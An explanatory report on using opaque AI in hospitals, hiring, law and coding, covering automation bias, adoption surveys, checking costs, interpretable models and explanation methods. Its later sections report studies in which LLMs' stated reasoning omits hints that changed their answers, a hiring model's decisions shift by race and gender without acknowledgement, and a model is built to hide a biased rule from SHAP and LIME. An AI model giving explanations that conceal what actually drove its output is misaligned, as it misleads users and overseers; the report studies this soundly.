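# Using opaque AI systems in healthcare, hiring, legal work and software development

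## How opaque AI systems enter decisions that people sign

An opaque AI system is one whose users cannot check how it turns inputs into outputs, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. Hospitals use such systems to estimate which patients are getting worse, employers use them to sort job applications, lawyers and judges use them to search and summarise the law, and software teams use them to write code. Usually the AI advises, ranks or drafts, and a person makes the final decision to approve or reject the result. A doctor still signs the order, and a lawyer still signs the brief.

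A signed decision that relies on an AI system normally involves two organisations. The developer builds the model or product. The deployer is the hospital, employer, firm or team that uses it, and it may know little more about how the model works than the patient or applicant does. This is a problem when a decision is disputed. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many laws presuppose a right to ask how someone reached a decision, as when a rejected candidate sues for discrimination. A recruiter who relied on a ranking that nobody can explain cannot fully answer. The deployer then needs other evidence that the system works, and it needs to know how much protection the recruiter's approval gave.

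### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its result: the owner keeps it secret, the user lacks the training to read it, or the model is too large and complex for anyone to follow.

In principle, a vendor can end the secrecy around a system by disclosing its documentation, its test results or the model itself. Vendors have commercial reasons to refuse, and sometimes a better reason, because people who know how a score works can game it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Lipton gives the example of credit scoring, where a borrower can improve a debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and keeping spending the same.

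When people lack the expertise to understand an AI system, disclosure is necessary but not enough. Publishing a model's code helps a statistician but does almost nothing for a ward nurse, who also needs training or a qualified person to read the material on the nurse's behalf.

Neither remedy removes complexity. A model passes Lipton's strictest test of transparency if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A nurse can do this with a six-item points score. Nobody can do it with a large language model (LLM), which is trained to produce text and may have billions of parameters. Lipton argues, against a common assumption, that the type of model does not determine whether it passes, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree also fails. Even a short formula can mislead its reader. In a simple model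 of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Most commercial products combine all three. A hospital that negotiates for documentation and hires a statistician will know much more about what it bought, but it still will not be able to trace why one patient scored 0.71 and another 0.44.

### Scores, texts and actions

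The oldest of these systems produce a score or a ranking. A developer trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, and the model assigns a number to each new case. Someone must then add a rule, typically a threshold, that turns the number into an alert or a place on a list. Suppose a hospital scores 200 inpatients. The system flags 30 of them at a threshold of 0.5 and 12 at a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold removes the alert for 18 patients without any change to the model, and the clinicians on the ward may never have discussed that setting.

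An LLM produces text, such as a chart summary, a reply to a patient, or a legal argument. There is no threshold to examine, and an error can appear in any sentence, worded as confidently as the correct sentences around it.

An agent is an LLM that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing and running code. Its output includes every action it took, but the person who approves the work often looks only at the final state. An early mistake, such as misreading an instruction, can affect every later step and leave little trace in the result.

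### From input to signature

Some hospitals use a model to warn staff of sepsis, a response to infection that damages the patient's own organs and can kill quickly. The electronic health record collects pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the model turns them into a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse calls a doctor, who examines the patient and either signs an order for antibiotics or dismisses the alert. The threshold therefore determines which patients get this visit. The nurse and doctor see the alert, usually the score, and perhaps a few readings that raised it, but not how the model weighs those readings, which patients its developer trained it on, or which other patients scored just below the threshold.

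The hidden part of a model can matter a great deal. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. Staff who used that score to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

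In hiring, software does more of the selecting. An employer receives 400 applications (the numbers are again invented). Software extracts job titles, dates and skills from each résumé, compares them with the job description and sorts the list. The recruiter opens the top 40 and signs off a shortlist of eight. The recruiter sees names, match scores and perhaps some highlighted skills, but not the reasons for the order or any résumé that fell below the top 40 because the software misread an unusual layout. The ranking removed the other 360 applications without anyone deciding against them individually.

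A draft brief looks more open because the lawyer can read everything they will sign. Many firms already have lawyers or staff use AI to write first drafts or summarise files, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). The lawyer enters the facts and the question, and the tool returns an argument with authorities, each of which the lawyer can look up and read. But the tool has also chosen the issues and their order, and the draft does not show the line of cases that the tool did not retrieve or the argument that a colleague starting from a blank page would have put first.

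A proposed code change goes through a similar review. A developer describes a fault, and an agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and submits the change for approval. By then, the agent has already decided where the fault is and how to fix it. The reviewer sees the altered lines, a description and a list of passed tests. A log may show which files the agent never opened and which fixes it tried and dropped, but the reviewer may not read it.

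These examples differ in how much a careful person can still check. A reviewer can run the code and a lawyer can read the cited cases, even without knowing how the system produced its output. A doctor given a sepsis score can examine the patient but cannot verify the probability at the time of the decision. An employer may never have the evidence to check a hiring system's recommendations, because it does not learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

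### How advice shapes a decision without making it

In all four cases the person is free to disagree, but the advice still shapes the decision. The plainest example is filtering, since nobody can choose an applicant they never saw. A doctor who reads "high risk" before examining the patient starts from that estimate and adjusts it, whereas a doctor who examines the patient first has an independent opinion to compare with the score. Advice can also frame the question. If a draft treats a dispute as one about contract interpretation, the lawyer may work on improving the contract argument and never consider a better claim in negligence.

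Reviewing an AI system's advice also uses up time for independent work. With one hour, the recruiter can spend nine seconds on each of 400 applications or ninety seconds on each of the top 40. Reading only the top 40 may be sensible, since the recruiter would make plenty of mistakes unaided at nine seconds per application. But it leaves no time to sample the rejected applications. Similarly, a lawyer who spends the afternoon checking the citations in a system's draft has no time left that afternoon for her own research.

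How much this matters depends on which inputs the system gets wrong. Lipton observes that people lose nothing by handing over control if a model errs only on inputs where they also err, but if it errs on inputs that people judge correctly, there may always be an advantage in keeping them in charge. That advantage exists only if people still form their own judgement, and each of the four effects makes that less likely.

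The resulting failure is best known as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss problems it fails to flag. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a patient whose racing pulse and low blood pressure come from internal bleeding after surgery. The doctor orders antibiotics, considers the matter handled and does not look for the bleed, which is an error of commission. Another patient has sepsis and has become confused and clammy, but the score stays under the alert threshold. A nurse who notices the change but waits until morning because there is no alert makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because there is no alert to review. A wrong decision that matches wrong advice does not prove automation bias, since the same doctor might have missed the bleed without an alert. Experimenters therefore compare people who receive the advice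 with people who work without it.

### How widespread these systems are

Adoption figures vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. The best source for US hospitals is a federal brief. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) found that 71 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or likely course, as a sepsis score does. A hospital with one model on one ward counts the same in these figures as a hospital with fifty across its campus. Use was also much more common in hospitals that belonged to multi-hospital systems (86 percent) than in independent ones (37 percent). Generative AI was less common. Research in *JAMA Network Open* found that 31.5 percent of 2,174 hospitals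 used it in 2024, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) says in its summary that 81 percent of physicians currently use AI professionally. In the underlying chart, only 72 percent had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice, and another 9 percent were unsure which uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Only 17 percent used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024.

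In a December 2025 survey of its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, found that 39 percent of organisations used AI in HR and 27 percent used it in recruiting. The HR figure was 60 percent among employers with at least 5,000 staff, so the share of applicants who encounter such a system is probably higher than the share of employers who use one. The data are unweighted, and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM's *Real Impact of AI in HR* (2026) lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. Resume Genius, a vendor, polled 1,000 US hiring managers for its 2026 report, and 35 percent reported using AI to screen or rank applications, according to Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The same poll found that 79 percent of companies use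 AI "somewhere" in hiring, which could include scheduling interviews.

Software is the hardest sector to compare with these. The best-known surveys of programmers come from companies that serve them, such as Stack Overflow, JetBrains and Google. These surveys rely on volunteers, so they don't sample the profession the way the hospital survey covers hospitals.

Lawyers have gone from occasional to routine use of AI within about two years, though no single survey tracks the whole change. The American Bar Association's 2024 survey of 512 attorneys in private practice found that 30 percent used AI, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports a survey by 8am, a software company that sells to law firms. By autumn 2025, nearly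 seven in ten of its more than 1,300 respondents, a different group from the bar association's, said they used generative AI for work. 8am also found that firms lag far behind individual practitioners in using AI, although two other surveys of firms give higher figures. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* cites the International Legal Technology Association's figure of 80 percent, which covers firms "using or exploring" the technology. All 40 of the large firms that itemised their tools for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) used legal AI products in 2025, but firms could choose which questions to answer.

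Judges use these tools too. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which Northwestern University researchers drew a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one listed AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Because nearly four in five judges did not respond, the true rates could be well above or below these. About a fifth of respondents formally prohibited AI in their chambers, a third permitted or encouraged it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy.

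## Deciding which tasks to give to a system that cannot be inspected

A deployer first chooses which task to give the system. The same LLM can summarise a patient's chart or recommend a dose, and a hospital that cannot inspect the model may reasonably accept the summaries and refuse the doses. To tell such tasks apart, a deployer can ask whether someone can check the result without knowing the reasons behind it, how long the check takes, whether anyone can undo a mistake, whether the correct answer later becomes known, and who bears the consequences of an error.

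### Five questions about a task

A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) ranks tasks by how easily their results can be checked, with proofs and formally verified code at one end. At the other end is open-ended research, which needs either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Most professional work lies between the two, so it helps to split it. *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises the same Google DeepMind team's rule of dividing a task until each part has a reliable check. A lawyer can look up the citations in a brief and compare its facts with the file, but she has no such check for the choice of argument, so that may be the part to keep for herself. The checker's knowledge matters too. Participants in the hackathons that *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) examined could not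 reliably judge AI output in fields they did not fully understand.

The time needed to check a system's output limits how much time a deployer can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that a workflow in which experts review every output can therefore never run more than about 3.7 times faster, even with a perfect model that answers instantly. Checking can also cost far more than generating. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard it is to fact-check AI-written misinformation, found that the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents and that checking it cost over 20 cents. People also tend to check less when they are short of time. Hackathon participants who preferred small, reviewable pieces of code accepted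 larger ones with less scrutiny under time pressure.

Requiring approval before an irreversible step often lets someone catch a mistake while it can still be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending it, which is not. A firm can let a system draft emails freely but require a person's approval before it sends them. Some mistakes are reversible in theory but may never be corrected. An employer could reopen a rejected application, but it has no reason to unless someone tells it that the rejection was wrong.

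The decision to give a task to a system that cannot be inspected depends on whether the deployer can later find out if its output was correct. A bad code change often breaks something that users notice. A sepsis score is harder to judge, because the alert may have changed what happened to the patient. If a patient stays well after an alert and antibiotics, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have had sepsis. A deployer who cannot find out which outputs were correct cannot estimate the error rate or tell whether the system is getting worse.

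The organisation that saves time by using an opaque system may not be the one harmed by its errors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a prisoner who serves years too long because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that built the score loses nothing.

The table applies the questions to the four tasks from the previous section.

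| Question | Sepsis alert | Ranking 400 job applications | Draft legal brief | Code change to fix a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check it without the reasons? | Partly: a doctor can examine the patient but cannot confirm the probability | Barely: a résumé does not show how the applicant would perform | Citations, yes; missing arguments, only through independent research | Mostly, as far as the tests cover the behaviour |
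| How long does the check take? | Minutes per alert, but nobody checks patients without one | Ten hours to read every application for ninety seconds | Hours | Minutes to run tests, longer to read the change |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | An unneeded dose can stop; a missed infection may kill | Until someone else has the job | Easily before filing, only partly afterwards | Usually, but not a leak or loss of data |
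| Does the truth come to light? | Often within days, though treatment blurs it | Only for the people hired | Opponents may find false citations; omissions can stay hidden | Often, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years |
| Who bears the error? | The patient | The rejected applicant | The client, then the lawyer | Users, then the software team |

The code change is the most suitable of the four tasks for an opaque system, and the hiring ranking is the least. An employer can change the hiring task so that the software only extracts each applicant's licences and dates of employment. A recruiter can then compare a sample with the résumés and correct the mistakes, and the employer can apply its own written criteria. A hospital cannot simplify sepsis prediction in this way, but it can have nurses examine a random sample of patients who triggered no alert. The US Food and Drug Administration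 also considers whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and the EU's AI Act classifies many hiring and medical systems as high-risk.

### When the time saved is worth the errors

For tasks that pass these questions, a simple rule compares the whole cost of working with the system and without it. Using the system pays when

time to generate + time to check + (rate of surviving errors × cost of an error)

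is less than

unaided time + (unaided error rate × cost of an error).

A system that speeds up a task can still lose time overall if more errors remain after review. In an invented example, a memo takes 60 minutes to write unaided, or 5 minutes to generate and 40 to check, so the system appears to save 15 minutes. But if the share of memos with an error left after review rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, and each error takes 1,200 minutes to fix, the expected time spent fixing errors rises from 12 minutes per memo to 36. The extra 24 minutes turn the 15-minute saving into a 9-minute loss.

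The time lost to a typical error is often the hardest number to agree on, so Lijo calculates the point at which the tool stops saving time by dividing the minutes saved by the extra error rate. For the memo, this is 15 divided by 0.02, or 750 minutes. A firm should use the system if it thinks a typical error takes up two hours of working time, but not if it thinks the figure is two days. Alternatively, if the firm keeps the 1,200-minute figure, its reviewers would have to bring surviving errors below 2.25 percent for the system to save time.

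The answer changes if the firm counts only its own time. Suppose it loses 300 of the 1,200 minutes and its client loses the rest. The extra errors then take 6 minutes of the firm's time per memo, so the firm would record a gain of 9 minutes per memo while the client loses 18.

Lijo applies the calculation to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4, now an old model, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60 percent were right. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could later catch and fix a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than doing the whole task without AI.

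Deployers need to measure how long tasks take and how often they contain errors, with and without AI, because people judge these poorly. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, some done with AI and some without. METR estimated that the work took 19 percent longer with AI, and the programmers misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. The AI tools they used are now out of date, but the misjudgement is a reason to time the work rather than survey the staff. To compare error rates, Lijo recommends that an auditor examine finished work of both kinds without knowing which was done with AI.

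A good record may eventually justify less checking, but it takes many cases to establish. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of drafts of a given kind contain an error, a deployer needs to audit about 300 of them and find no errors. A better AI system does not necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker who knows the system's error rate checks less when the system improves, so the work gets faster but about as many errors survive. His only direct test of the model used AI reviewers, so it is still unclear how far people behave this way.

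The rule is also poorly suited to rare disasters. Because it uses expected loss, it counts one death as equivalent to some number of small delays, and it obscures the risk that one fault will repeat across thousands of cases. A hospital should first set the rate of serious errors it will accept, then use the rule only to choose among systems that meet that limit.

### Whether to use opaque models at all

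Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use models simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions. Her main point is that readable models need not be less accurate. She says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between them and more complex models on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

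Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The CORELS algorithm, which searches for short lists of rules, produced a model with only three rules. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

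The short model is easier to use correctly and to dispute. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge can see that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A defendant can also read the rules and object to their use of sex as a factor. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the owner released it. The comparison shows that the secret model was no more accurate in this case, but it is weaker evidence about models that are too complex to read.

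Later research supports her in part. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. They did not test opaque models, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. No readable method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, so a vendor's failure with one is weak evidence that the others would fail too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, compete with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat the standard readable models on nearly all of its test datasets and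 roughly matched the opaque ones on several, which suggests that the standard models had given up some accuracy and that better design can recover much of it.

Simple models may also hold up better when conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the neural network fell from 0.954 in its training period to 0.760 later, while a simple formula barely changed, from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts the formula as the winner because it changed less. The neural network still scored slightly higher in the later period, but a hospital that relied on its earlier score would have been badly misled about how well it would work.

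The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case for medicine in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood (recounted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Patients still benefited from both drugs. If a hospital rejects a more accurate model because it is opaque, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the better model would have avoided. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if no other benefit outweighs that harm. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats the point about aspirin and lithium as the best objection to its own view.

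Rudin and London disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin's proposed mandate would ban an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable one performs equally well, and London objects to giving up accuracy. Both positions support replacing COMPAS with the three rules. They disagree about how often opaque models are more accurate, which a deployer can investigate for its own task. The deployer could start with the results reported under Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable methods performed.

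Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate prediction does not automatically make patients healthier, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with it. Experts often reject advice from systems they find opaque, even when following it would improve their results. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. This is plausible, but it is a reason to test the doctor and the model together, and the opaque model might do better in such a test.

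The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, whereas a test of a diagnostic model often measures only agreement with past records. A model's performance can also change with the patients, the equipment or the vendor's next update, while lithium is the same substance in every hospital. The pneumonia model described earlier would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but a doctor who could read it might have spotted the link with asthma before anyone relied on it.

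Accuracy is also less decisive when a hospital is choosing who gets a scarce treatment. *"Just" Accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure for these choices requires an explanation. A patient who takes lithium wants it to work, but someone refused an intensive-care bed may want to know why another patient came first.

### Comparing the system with human judgement

A common defence of opaque systems is that people are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and can invent reasons afterwards. A recruiter who says that a candidate lacked "presence" may not know what caused that impression. People can also be less accurate than these systems. London says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate how well they can predict and undervalue statistical methods.

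It is inconsistent to forbid opaque systems while trusting every unexplained human hunch, but the two kinds of opacity may carry different risks. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that societies have worked hard to understand how people make decisions and to build safeguards against human bias. They have had less time to do the same for computers, and people tend to assume that computers are objective, so someone who receives a wrong decision may never think to challenge it. Software can also spread an error further. If ten employers buy the same ranking software, one misreading can exclude an applicant from all of them, whereas an applicant rejected by one recruiter may succeed with another who has different prejudices.

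In other respects, a model is easier to test than a person. An employer can run the same résumé through a fixed model a thousand times, changing only the name, and compare the scores. This test would not work on a recruiter, who would remember the résumé.

Human reasons are an imperfect safeguard, even where the law requires them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how US courts, which cannot easily follow the science behind agency decisions, came to rely on records, stated reasons and disclosure. These often replaced checking whether the decision was right. In one recent case, an agency took three years and wrote a 200-page preamble to change a single number in an air-quality standard. Reasons still matter to the person affected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that families and doctors often come into conflict over ending treatment because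 nobody was open about what to expect, and a more accurate prognosis would not fix that by itself.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten people's control over their own lives whether a human or a machine makes it. An employer that follows this would hold its recruiters and its software to the same standard. Each would need a record of accuracy and a reason that the applicant could use, and the employer should not excuse a failure in one by pointing to the other.

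### Where a readable model is a real alternative

A readable model is a serious option when the inputs fit in a table and the output is a score or a category, as in predicting sepsis or hospital readmission, or checking applicants against stated requirements. Hospitals already use hundreds of point-based scores that doctors devised by hand, and Rudin describes algorithms that build similar ones from data. Building a model this way takes more computing time and expert effort than building an ordinary opaque model, and many organisations lack staff who can do it. A hospital buying a risk score can still ask the vendor for the best readable alternative and compare the two on its own patients.

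Medical images are a harder case because the individual pixels mean nothing alone, and neural networks are much better than other methods at using them. Rudin says that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy, for example by making the network compare a new case with past ones. That helps a radiologist question a result, but the network is still much harder to understand than a model that consists of three rules on a page.

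Nobody has a readable substitute, such as a short list of rules, that can write a competent brief or repair an unfamiliar program, and Rudin's evidence concerns prediction rather than drafting. The realistic alternatives are a person working unaided, a template, or a search tool that finds sources and leaves the writing to the lawyer. However, a person can read and check the draft itself, unlike a score.

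Deployers can use this difference by giving the opaque system the tasks that produce readable results. An LLM could extract a patient's smoking history from old clinic notes and show the sentence it relied on. A nurse would confirm the entry, and the hospital would then calculate the risk using a published points score. The LLM can still overlook a relevant note, so the hospital would need to search a sample of full records for omissions.

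## Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Many AI systems supply an explanation with each output, and a buyer who cannot inspect the model may accept the explanation instead. For example, a sepsis score comes with the three readings that raised it most, and an LLM that recommends against an applicant writes a paragraph about missing experience. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output, and a reader cannot judge this by how sensible it sounds. Experts are especially likely to judge it that way. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, cite research in which experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew.

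*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. In its example, an LLM compares two applicants for a nursing job: a 54-year-old man who is highly intelligent and compassionate, and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The LLM favours the woman by 74 percent to 26. An explanation that cites only her problem-solving skills is incomplete if her sex also raised her rating, and unsound if she would have received the same rating without those skills.

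### How SHAP divides a score among its inputs

The usual explanation for a system's score is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used methods. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

In an invented example, a sepsis model uses only pulse, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model gives the average patient on the ward a risk of 11 percent and one patient a risk of 71 percent. SHAP divides the 60-point difference among the three readings.

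SHAP starts by estimating what the model would predict from only some of the patient's measurements. To leave out blood pressure, SHAP fills in blood pressures from other patients, runs the model on each version and averages the results. For example, the average prediction might be 17 percent with only pulse, 23 percent with only blood pressure and 29 percent with only lactate. With two measurements, it might be 41 percent for pulse and blood pressure, 41 percent for pulse and lactate, and 53 percent for blood pressure and lactate.

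SHAP then reveals the readings one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the prediction. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

| Order in which the readings are revealed | Pulse | Blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, blood pressure, lactate | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Pulse, lactate, blood pressure | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Blood pressure, pulse, lactate | 18 | 12 | 30 |
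| Blood pressure, lactate, pulse | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Lactate, pulse, blood pressure | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, pulse | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Average | 13 | 22 | 25 |

The three averages add up to 60. In general, the attribution for a feature *i* is the average of v(S and *i*) − v(S) over all orders in which the features can be revealed. S is the set of features revealed before *i*, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only those features are revealed. Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders, so in practice the software samples some of them or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

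A nurse who sees "lactate +25" learns that this reading raised the score most, compared with the average patient on this ward. The credits would differ if the comparison group were intensive-care patients. They also don't show how readings combine. The pulse adds 6 points when it is the only reading the model has, and 18 when the model also has the blood pressure. The credits describe the model rather than the illness, so the 25 points do not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would lower the risk of sepsis.

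*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods like SHAP show which features mattered most but not what association the model had learned. SHAP could have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk in the pneumonia model from the first section, but a doctor would still have had to work out why.

### Heat maps and hidden rules

For an X-ray or a scan, an attribution method usually colours the pixels it scores as important. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested such heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods passed the test, but others produced maps that barely changed. Those maps cannot be showing what the network learned, and may just be tracing edges in the picture.

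In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could hide a biased rule from attribution methods. These methods test a model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience. The team built a model that detected the altered cases and applied a harmless rule to them, but decided real cases by race. The attributions then pointed mostly to the harmless rule. A vendor would have to do this on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP usually conceals bias. But a buyer should not accept attributions as proof of fairness from a vendor with a motive to cheat. Comparing the model's decisions on real applicants of different races would have exposed the biased rule.

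Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of Adebayo's findings about heat maps came from the image tasks the team had chosen rather than from the methods. But they also concluded that nobody had a good general way to tell whether a heat map was right, so their work did little to restore confidence in the maps. A hospital can still ask a vendor whether its maps change when the model's weights are replaced with random values, but it usually can't run that check itself because the check requires access to the model.

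### Reasons that a model writes out

An LLM can explain its answer in words, which are easier to read than a list of scores. But the explanation comes from the same model as the answer, and the model can produce a plausible argument for an answer it reached another way.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a question, asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and looking at the cases where the model switches to that answer. Since the hint made the difference, a complete explanation would mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from two academic tests. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Explanations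 that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model has given its real reason.

Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and recorded 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, at 79.4 percent for a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both studies, acknowledged the hint 74.8 percent of the time in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates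 to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore applies only to the model and test that produced it, and a vendor cannot use it for another product.

Results on medical questions are worse. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 changed between 72 and 82 percent of their answers. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did, yet Claude still changed 77 percent of its answers. Such a hint is cruder than most of what a patient's chart contains, but charts do contain colleagues' mistaken first guesses.

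Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the clinical facts instead. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic", and the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning the team could read, 72.9 percent of edits like this were not reflected in either the reasoning or the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The failure to include the new fact in the reasoning is more troubling. The measure penalizes models for ignoring details a doctor would also ignore, and these models were small. But damaging the written reasoning also left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the answers depended little on it.

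A model can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 medical licensing questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that, on one exam question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations frequently omitted both. They always mentioned the physical examination, which had very little effect.

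In hiring, a model's explanation may omit a fact that the law forbids employers to use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one setting, the model recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male candidates. Changing these signals flipped its decision for 63 résumés, and none of its explanations acknowledged race or gender.

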